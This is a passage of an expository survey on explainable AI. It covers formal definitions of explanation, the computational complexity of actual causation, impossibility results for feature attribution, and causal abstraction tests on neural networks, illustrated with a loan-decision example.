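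Haufe and colleagues propose that such methods must have the *statistical association property*, meaning that any feature they mark as important is statistically associated with the target. They argue that without it people can't safely use importance scores to check a model against expert knowledge, discover new relationships, or choose what to change in the world. For example, a hiring model might give weight to a protected attribute, such as sex, to remove that attribute's influence on another feature, and a regulator could mistake this for discrimination.

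The methods may still be faithful, because the model does add *X*₂ and a report that left it out would misdescribe the computation. The example shows that "importance" can mean either what the model uses or what carries information about the target. A log records what the model uses, while a good justification has to deal with what carries information about the target. Haufe and colleagues accept that different people need different notions of correctness. Their main complaint is that the inventors of a method often don't say which notion they have in mind. LIME's inventors never defined which features it *ought* to highlight, so the algorithm itself serves as the definition of importance, and there is no separate standard by which its output could be wrong.

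Haufe and colleagues recommend the opposite order: finding out what users need to know, turning this into a formal problem, designing a method for that problem, analysing it mathematically, testing it on artificial data for which the right answer is known, and only then improving things like robustness. The second step is the hard one because, as they admit, one can't readily prove that a formal problem captures what people wanted. They suggest seeking consensus among experts from several disciplines. An approach called Pattern, which relates a linear model to each feature separately, gives *X*₂ no importance in this example.

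### How rare formal definitions are

Moshkovitz and colleagues tried to measure how common the problem is by examining 617 papers on explainability from six meetings of three leading machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) between 2023 and 2025. By their count, only 11% gave a formal definition of explainability or interpretability, while 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution. About 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% to include a user study.

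The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to do the counting. They searched abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability", then had the model decide which papers were mainly about explaining machine learning models and answer twenty true-or-false questions about each one. The questions covered only what a paper claimed, because the researchers didn't trust the model to judge whether the claim was sound. To check the model's answers, they answered 25 randomly chosen questions about particular papers themselves, and agreed with it 88% of the time.

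That is 22 answers out of 25, from a total of more than 12,000. With a sample this small, true agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The checks were also spread across all twenty questions, so on average only one or two would have concerned formal definitions. Since the measured error rate is about as large as the 11% share with formal definitions, the true share could well be half or double that. The share was low at all six meetings, between 7% and 16%, which is somewhat reassuring. The figure for new methods is too high for such errors to change the conclusion, but it doesn't show that explainability is unusual, because the researchers give no comparable figure for machine learning papers in general.

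They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen said they hadn't known how to check the quality of an explanation, and nine said it was unclear how to choose a method's parameters. LIME, for instance, needs a setting for how far from the original input to look, and its inventors didn't say how this should affect what the explanation means. Whoever chooses the settings in such tools is making the programmer's missing decisions.

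### Whether definitions have to come first

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, think this search for new definitions is largely unnecessary, because philosophers of science already have several good ones. They take a program that classifies the density of breast tissue in mammograms, using a neural network with eighteen layers, and explain it in four familiar ways:

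- A *deductive* explanation lists the network's weights, its connections and the numbers in the image, and derives the classification from them.
- A *statistical* explanation cites the training procedure and data to show why the program is probably accurate.
- A *causal* explanation follows the signals through the network.
- A *mechanistic* explanation describes its parts and what each one does.

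They then argue that any of these remains an explanation however complex it is. If we replace one law in a deduction with a hundred laws that together imply it, the conclusion still follows. The longer argument is harder to understand, but it is still an explanation. On their view, people who call accurate networks unexplainable have misdescribed the problem, which is that the networks are hard to understand. Their remedy is *interpretation*, which means turning one explanation into another that people find easier to understand.

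Defenders of van Fraassen's or Achinstein's theory would object that something nobody can follow hasn't explained anything. Erasmus and colleagues reply that people can explain things they don't understand, and that separating explanation from understanding shows where the difficulty lies. The distinction is useful, but it leaves them with a very broad definition of explanation. A printout of every operation in a network qualifies. So does an argument with irrelevant premises, which they say make an explanation worse but don't disqualify it. The lender could meet their definition by enclosing its rule and a copy of the file.

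Their proposal also doesn't save the programmer any work. To turn the full record into a letter, she still has to decide what to leave out, for whom, and how to check that the short version is right. The proposal assigns these decisions to interpretation.

Others accept that the definitions are missing but doubt that they need to come first. Deep learning worked long before anyone had a good theory of it, and quick experiments with new explanation methods may help people now, while foundational work can take years. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 26 of the 34 respondents said that explanation methods had helped them at least moderately, which gives this view some support. The researchers warn that people with good experiences may have been more likely to reply, and that earlier work found people were enthusiastic about tools they misunderstood.

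Moshkovitz and colleagues don't want researchers to stop developing methods, but they answer that deep learning had a clear sign of progress because its predictions improved on shared tests. Explanation has no such sign, so researchers can't easily tell a better method from a more appealing one. Palacio and colleagues draw a similar lesson from research on adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to a picture make a classifier give the wrong label. Many proposed defences soon failed, partly because their inventors hadn't agreed on what an attacker could do or how small the changes had to be.

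Their argument seems right for claims that a method is correct, but not for every use of a method. A developer who finds a bug with the help of a vague heat map can confirm the bug without the map, whereas a refused applicant usually has no independent way to check the letter. A definition can also be useful before it is final. Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause went through three versions, each exact enough for a counterexample to refute.

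## Formal results on cost, conflict and uniqueness

Once a definition is precise enough for a counterexample to refute, people can also ask how much computing it takes to apply. The loan refusal takes almost none, because there are only eight combinations of facts. But each additional yes-or-no fact doubles that number, so thirty facts have more than a billion combinations. Even with unlimited computing, the requirements for an explanation may contradict each other, or many different explanations may meet them.

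### The cost of deciding what caused an outcome

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input:

- *P* contains the problems that a program can solve in *polynomial time*, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.
- *NP* contains yes-or-no problems where a program can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one is hard, as with a very large sudoku.
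- *co-NP* is the mirror image, where a program can quickly check a counterexample that makes the answer "no".
- *D₁ᴾ* contains problems that join a question from NP to one from co-NP, so that the answer is "yes" only if both answers are.
- *Σ₂ᴾ* contains problems like "Is there a move that works whatever my opponent does next?"
- *Σ₃ᴾ* adds one more move after the opponent's reply.
- *D₂ᴾ* joins a question from Σ₂ᴾ to the mirror image of one.

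A problem is *complete* for a class if it is as hard as anything in that class. Most computer scientists believe that no quick method solves every case of an NP-complete problem, though nobody has proved it.

Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz showed in 2002 that deciding actual causes under Halpern and Pearl's 2001 definition is NP-complete if every variable is binary, and Σ₂ᴾ-complete otherwise. Halpern and Pearl corrected the definition in 2005 in response to a story in which A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C loads and fires his own gun, killing a prisoner. The 2001 definition counts A's loading as a cause of the death. To exclude it, they added a check on every subset of the variables set to hypothetical values. The check makes the problem D₂ᴾ-complete, which is harder, as Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues proved in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*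 (2014). The 2015 definition holds variables fixed only at their actual values, so it doesn't need the check, and Halpern proved that the complexity drops to D₁ᴾ. The NP part is condition AC2, the search for variables to hold fixed, and the co-NP part is AC3, which requires that no smaller cause would do.

Halpern proves that the search is hard by turning any logical formula, such as "(*A* or *B*) and not (*A* and *B*)", into a question about causes. In his model, *A* and *B* each copy the position of a switch, and a lamp is on when the switch is on and the formula is true. At the start everything is off. The switch's being off is an actual cause of the lamp's being off if the lamp would light when the switch is turned on and some choice of copies is frozen at "off". Frozen copies make their letters false in the formula, and the other copies follow the switch and make theirs true. The switch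 is therefore a cause exactly when some choice of true and false letters makes the formula true. In this example, freezing *A* works. Deciding whether a formula has such a choice is the *satisfiability* problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem, so a quick method for finding causes would also solve satisfiability quickly.

Explanations in Halpern and Pearl's sense take more computation because they must hold in every situation the explainee considers possible. Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2003) worked out how much more in *Complexity Results for Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach*, using the 2001 definition of cause. Each problem in the table is complete for the class shown.

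| Question | Yes-or-no variables | Any variables |
|---|---|---|
| Is this an actual cause? (2001 definition) | NP | Σ₂ᴾ |
| Is this an actual cause? (2005 definition) | D₂ᴾ | D₂ᴾ |
| Is this an actual cause? (2015 definition) | D₁ᴾ | D₁ᴾ |
| Is this an explanation? | D₁ᴾ | D₂ᴾ |
| Do some of these variables provide an explanation? | Σ₂ᴾ | Σ₃ᴾ |

These results for explanations assume that somebody has listed all the situations one by one. That is easy for the lender's clerk because she considers only eight combinations possible. With twenty facts there would be over a million, so she would describe them by a rule instead. Eiter and Lukasiewicz show that recognising an explanation is even harder when the situations are described by a rule.

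Some kinds of model are much easier to analyze. In *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach* (2013), Eiter and Lukasiewicz give polynomial-time methods for models that form a tree, where each variable directly influences only one other and has a limited number of values and direct causes. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) covers fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to show how component failures combine into a system failure. Deciding whether something is a cause in a fault tree takes polynomial time under the 2015 definition but is NP-complete under the two older ones.

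The loan rule with only the facts and the decision has the form of a fault tree, since it combines the facts with "and" and "or". The model that includes the order of the checks doesn't, because its equation for finding a default contains a "not". It isn't the other kind of tree either, because the result of the first test influences two other variables. This hardly matters with three facts, but a lender with a bigger program couldn't rely on these two shortcuts for a faithful report.

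### The cost of a guaranteed explanation

The time needed to find a minimal set of facts that guarantees an output (an abductive explanation) depends on the type of program being explained. Marques-Silva lists several types for which finding one takes polynomial time, including decision trees. A decision tree tests one fact after another until it reaches a decision. To check whether the default alone guarantees a refusal, an algorithm lets the other two facts take any value and searches for a path that fits the default and ends in an approval. There is none, so the default is enough. A tree has only one path to each endpoint, so the check is quick even for a large tree.

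Finding the *smallest* such set is harder. For the refused applicant, {*D*} and {*L*, *S*} are both minimal because neither contains anything superfluous, but {*D*} is the smallest. Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding the smallest set is NP-complete for decision trees and Σ₂ᴾ-complete for neural networks. A lender who promises the shortest guaranteed answer therefore needs much more computing than one who promises an answer without superfluous parts.

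Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that, for neural networks built from a common type of unit, even the basic check of whether some permitted input changes the output is NP-complete. In 2019 Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva computed guaranteed explanations for networks with one hidden layer of up to twenty neurons. Marques-Silva reports that medium and large networks have been a challenge since then. Recent methods handle more complex networks by guaranteeing only that the output stays the same for inputs within a chosen distance of the original. This weaker guarantee lets researchers use existing tools for testing a network's robustness.

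### What current solvers can handle

A complexity class describes the worst cases, and Marques-Silva warns against treating it as a practical barrier. Programs for the satisfiability problem have improved enormously and often solve large cases quickly. Research on actual causation partly supports him. According to *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (2019), brute-force methods worked only for models with fewer than thirty variables. In *From Checking to Inference*, Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020) translated the problem into a form that existing optimisation programs accept. This let them check a proposed cause in seconds in models with more than 8,000 yes-or-no variables.

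Finding every cause is much harder than checking one. In *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) describe their method as the first guaranteed to find all the actual causes and nothing else. It works backwards through the model's equations from the outcome that didn't happen to the combinations of values that could have produced it. The method is practical for models with up to 15 variables. Responsibility scores require a similar search, and Bertossi notes that computing them for classifiers is intractable even when all the features are yes-or-no.

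In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) look for all the actual causes of a neural network's prediction. Their running example is a bank's network that estimates an applicant's risk of default from five yes-or-no facts, such as high expenses and negative cash flow. A structural model links the facts, so a change in expenses can also change the cash flow.

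The search assigns each variable one of three roles: changed, frozen, or free to follow its equation. With 28 variables, there are about 23 trillion (3²⁸) possible assignments, so the program groups them and calculates a lower and an upper limit on the network's output for each group. Suppose a score of 0.5 or more counts as high risk, and the applicant got 0.66. If a group's lower limit is at least 0.5, nothing in it changes the verdict, and the program discards the group. If the upper limit is below 0.5, the program has found a change that reverses the verdict. Otherwise, it splits the group and tries again.

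The method found all the minimal causes within three minutes per case in models with up to 28 variables, and it finished about two thirds of the cases with 30 variables in that time. 68.7% of the cases had more than one minimal cause. Strobel and colleagues also tested the method on data from SNAP, the American food assistance programme. When they ignored the links between the inputs, the median number of reported causes more than doubled, and 14.9% of the causes were spurious according to their structural model.

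These models include the network's inputs but not its neurons, so they can't show what happened inside it. Making every neuron a variable would show this, but a modern network has far more than 28 neurons.

### Attributions that leave out the direction of change

An *attribution method*, such as Shapley values, gives each input feature a number. It is *complete* if the numbers add up to the difference between the program's output and the baseline. It is *linear* if combining two programs, for example by adding their outputs, combines their attributions in the same way. Both properties sound desirable, and Shapley values have both.

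Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a complete and linear attribution method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a program behaves if the program could be any member of a moderately rich class. Neural networks easily form such a class. The result covers common uses of attributions, such as finding out how the output changes near a particular input, whether the program relies on a spurious feature, and what an applicant could change to get a different decision.

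A small example shows the idea. Two programs each calculate a risk score from income alone, and the five income levels are equally common.

| Income | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score, program A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Risk score, program B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Both programs have an average risk score of 0.5, and both give 0.6 to an applicant who earns 30,000. Since income is the only feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal the difference between the applicant's score and the average, which is +0.1 in both cases. But a higher income would lower this applicant's score under program A and raise it under program B. Someone who sees only the +0.1 can't tell which program produced it. Linearity extends the argument to programs with several features, where completeness alone would fix only the sum of the attributions.

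Marques-Silva gives an example in which Shapley values mislead about which feature matters. A program takes three features. If the first is 1, the output is 1/2 whatever the others are, and if the first is 0, the output depends on the other two. For the input (1, 1, 2), the output is 1/2, and changing the first feature to 0 changes it to 0. Yet with the average over all inputs as the baseline, the Shapley values are 0 for the first feature, −1/16 for the second and −1/4 for the third. They sum, as they should, to the difference between the output of 1/2 and the average of 13/16. Someone who used these values to decide which feature to change would ignore the first, even though the output cannot change unless that feature does.

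The theorem doesn't apply if one of its assumptions fails. If the program is known to be a simple weighted sum, a feature's attribution is its weight times its distance from the average. Anyone who knows that an applicant's income is below average can then work out the direction of its effect. A method can also give up completeness and report the slope at the applicant's own income, which is what people wanted to know. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the program on changed inputs. To find out whether a higher income would help this applicant, the lender can enter 40,000 and look at the score. This often works better than a complicated attribution method and is easier to explain.

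### Robust advice and useful advice

People often want attributions to be *robust*, so that a tiny change in an application doesn't greatly change the explanation. They also want attributions to provide *recourse*, by pointing towards a change that would get the applicant a better decision. Hidde Fokkema, Rianne de Heide and Tim van Erven proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot Be Robust* (2023) that no single attribution method can do both for every program.

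Suppose a lender offers small loans of up to 5,000 and large loans of 15,000 or more, and refuses requests in between. Applicants can change their request by at most 6,000. The explanation is one number, negative if the applicant should ask for less and positive if she should ask for more.

1. Someone who asked for 6,000 can reach 5,000 but not 15,000, so the number must be negative.
2. Someone who asked for 14,000 can reach 15,000 but not 5,000, so the number must be positive.
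3. If the method is robust, the number changes continuously as the request grows from 6,000 to 14,000, so at some request in between it is zero.
4. The person who made that request gets no direction, although every refused applicant can reach an approval by changing the request by 6,000 or less.

The method therefore gives that person no recourse. Fokkema and colleagues use more general versions of this argument and give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP and other popular methods.

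One way to avoid the problem is to let the explanation contain several answers, so that someone who asked for 10,000 could learn that either 5,000 or 15,000 would be approved. Another is to apply the method only to programs where the useful change is always in the same direction. The lender could also promise recourse only through smaller changes. If applicants could change their requests by at most 4,000, someone who asked for 10,000 would have no recourse, and zero would be the correct answer.

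Robustness seems to be the easier requirement to give up. If two people ask for 9,990 and 10,010, it is reasonable to advise the first to ask for less and the second to ask for more, because each piece of advice is correct and is for the nearer option. But if robustness is not required, a sudden jump in the advice no longer shows that something is wrong with the method.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a related conflict, in which no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose the lender trains a network twice on the same data, which include each applicant's salary and income tax. One network may rely more on salary and the other more on tax, while both predict equally well. (Statisticians call such a spread of equally good models the *Rashomon* effect.) A faithful ranking has to put salary first for one network and tax first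 for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. A complete ranking, in a different sense of "complete" from Bilodeau's, has to put one of the two features above the other, so it can't resolve the conflict by ranking them equally.

The proof is four lines long, and a computer has checked it. The logic is therefore settled, but each lender would have to find out from its own data whether two equally good models really disagree. An obvious way around the result is to leave salary and tax tied in the ranking. But stability may be the wrong goal for the applicant, because one particular network refused her, and a ranking that is true of a typical network may be false of that one.

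### From neurons to an algorithm

There are many true causal statements about a network's internals. For example, the bird classifier's label might depend on the activation of filter 2, and an engineer could confirm this by switching the filter off. But this doesn't help a birdwatcher understand the label, because she doesn't know what the filter detects.

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe the problem using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. The *computational* level covers what problem a system solves and why, the *algorithmic* level covers the procedure it uses, and the *implementational* level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Engineers understand the hardware that runs a language model, and they know the exact series of matrix multiplications that turns input into output. But they still can't predict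 many of the model's abilities, and they lack a description of its procedure in terms that people can follow.

Checking whether such a description is true of the network is harder than writing it. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that simplified accounts of a network's internals use the researcher's concepts, which people may mistake for the network's own. *Causal abstraction* is a way to test whether such an account fits the network. Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced it for neural networks in 2021, building on a theory of when one causal model is a simplified version of another.

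Suppose the lender has trained a network that makes the same decisions as its old program. An engineer thinks that the network first works out whether the applicant has both a low income and a short history (*T*), and then refuses if *T* holds or there is a default. She also thinks that a certain group of neurons stores *T*. She can test this with *interchange interventions*:

1. She runs the network on an applicant with a low income, a long history and no default. *T* is false, and the network approves.
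2. She runs it on an applicant with a low income, a short history and no default. *T* is true, and the network refuses.
3. She runs the first application again, but replaces the activity of the chosen neurons with their activity from the second run, and lets the rest of the network continue.
4. Her simple model predicts a refusal, because *T* is now true. She checks whether the network refuses.

She repeats this for many pairs of applications. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of runs in which the network's output matches the prediction. A high score suggests that these neurons play the causal role of *T*. The test can distinguish networks that make identical decisions. If the network had only memorised the eight verdicts, or stored the income and the history separately until the last step, swapping these neurons should often give the wrong result.

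### Too many algorithms that fit

The test requires a *map* that specifies which patterns of activity count as "*T* is true". Networks rarely keep one variable in one neuron, so researchers usually look for combinations of many neurons. Most researchers allow only *linear* maps, which add up the neurons' activities with fixed weights. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require maps to be linear.

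Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, if the map is unrestricted, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. The main assumption is that different inputs still produce different activity in the part of the network under study. In the loan example there are eight possible applications, and therefore eight patterns of activity. A lookup table can assign each pattern whatever value the algorithm requires, and it can also specify which pattern to insert so that the network gives the predicted output. The same method works equally well for the program that reads the default first. The perfect score therefore comes from the map and gives no information about the network.

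They also showed this in practice with language models. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They took networks with random weights, which couldn't do the task, and trained flexible maps between these networks and an algorithm that can. The interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%.

Hilary Putnam raised this kind of problem in 1988, when he argued that every ordinary physical object runs every simple program if we may match physical states to computational ones however we like. His argument needed very artificial mappings, which made it easy to dismiss. Sutter and colleagues used mappings that a computer can learn from data.

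Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem without such powerful maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, they trained networks on simple logical functions, such as "exactly one of *A* and *B* is true" (XOR). The networks were small enough that the researchers could list and test every candidate explanation. They tried both of the usual strategies. One looks for a *circuit*, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour without the rest, and then interprets it. The other starts with an algorithm and looks for a place in the network that matches it.

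Neither strategy gave a unique answer. In one network trained on XOR, 85 different circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, with an average of more than 500 consistent interpretations per circuit. Several algorithms matched the same network, and a single algorithm matched it in several places. The networks were tiny, and researchers can't list every candidate for a large one, but there seems to be no reason why a larger network would have fewer.

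Having several explanations isn't always a problem, because they can all be true. {*D*} and {*L*, *S*} each guarantee the applicant's refusal. Similarly, two circuits may be backups for each other, and a good account of the network would mention both. Incompatible explanations are a problem, however. "The program checked the income first and never read the default" and "The program read the default first and never checked the income" can't both be true of the same decision. If both pass the test, the test isn't strict enough to show the applicant what happened.

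### Choosing among explanations that fit

The most direct reply is to allow only linear maps. A match is then much harder to get by accident, so it is stronger evidence. But this assumes that networks store their variables linearly. If a network stores *T* nonlinearly, the engineer will find no match and may wrongly conclude that it doesn't compute *T*. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs to be combined with assumptions about how networks store information, and those assumptions need their own evidence.

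Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard argued in 2025 that prediction and generalisation should help decide whether a network really implements an algorithm. The engineer could fit her map on some applications and test it on kinds she had held back. A lookup table would fail because it has no entries for new applications. This is a good test for large networks, but it is of little use in the loan example, which has only eight possible applications. A flexible map may also generalise well to new cases that resemble the old ones, as Sutter and colleagues' maps did.

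In *Evaluating Explanations*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi (2025) use the philosophy of science to identify further qualities that make one explanation better than another, called *explanatory virtues*. These include accuracy, simplicity, the ability to unify different phenomena, and the physicist David Deutsch's requirement that a good explanation be hard to vary, so that changing any detail spoils it. Deutsch's requirement counts strongly against unrestricted maps, since one can replace the algorithm with almost any other and adjust the map to fit.

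Ayonrinde and Jaburi think *compact proofs* are promising because they take several virtues into account. In this approach, researchers use their explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its performance. If the explanation captures how the network works, the proof can be much shorter than a check of every input. A wrong explanation would normally lead to a weak guarantee or a long proof. So far this has worked only for small networks.

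Simplicity can favor a false explanation. The simplest account of the applicant's refusal is that she has a default, but this is false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that researchers still need a clear definition of simplicity. It seems safer to use virtues such as simplicity only to choose among explanations that have passed strict causal tests, and to accept that some explanations may still tie.

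It may also be a mistake to look for one correct account of a network's internals. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation might be good enough if it lets people predict and control what the network does. Pafla and colleagues go further and would call a system "explainable" only if it gives people dependable ways to check and correct it. They imagine a clinic that adds up points to decide whether a patient with chest pain should see a cardiologist the same day. An abnormal heart trace adds 1 point, a raised level of troponin (a protein released by damaged heart muscle) adds 1, and an age over 65 adds 1/2, while a clear cause outside the heart subtracts 1. Patients with at least 2 points go straight to the cardiologist. A 70-year-old with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points, and a high troponin result raises her score to 2.5, so staff can see exactly what changed the decision.

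After the imaginary clinic switches to a chatbot, a doctor asks it what would happen if only the troponin result were different. The chatbot answers that this "depends on the overall picture", which gives her nothing to check. This example is a reasonable argument for using a points system where one works well enough, but it doesn't explain the decisions of clinics and lenders that keep using chatbots.
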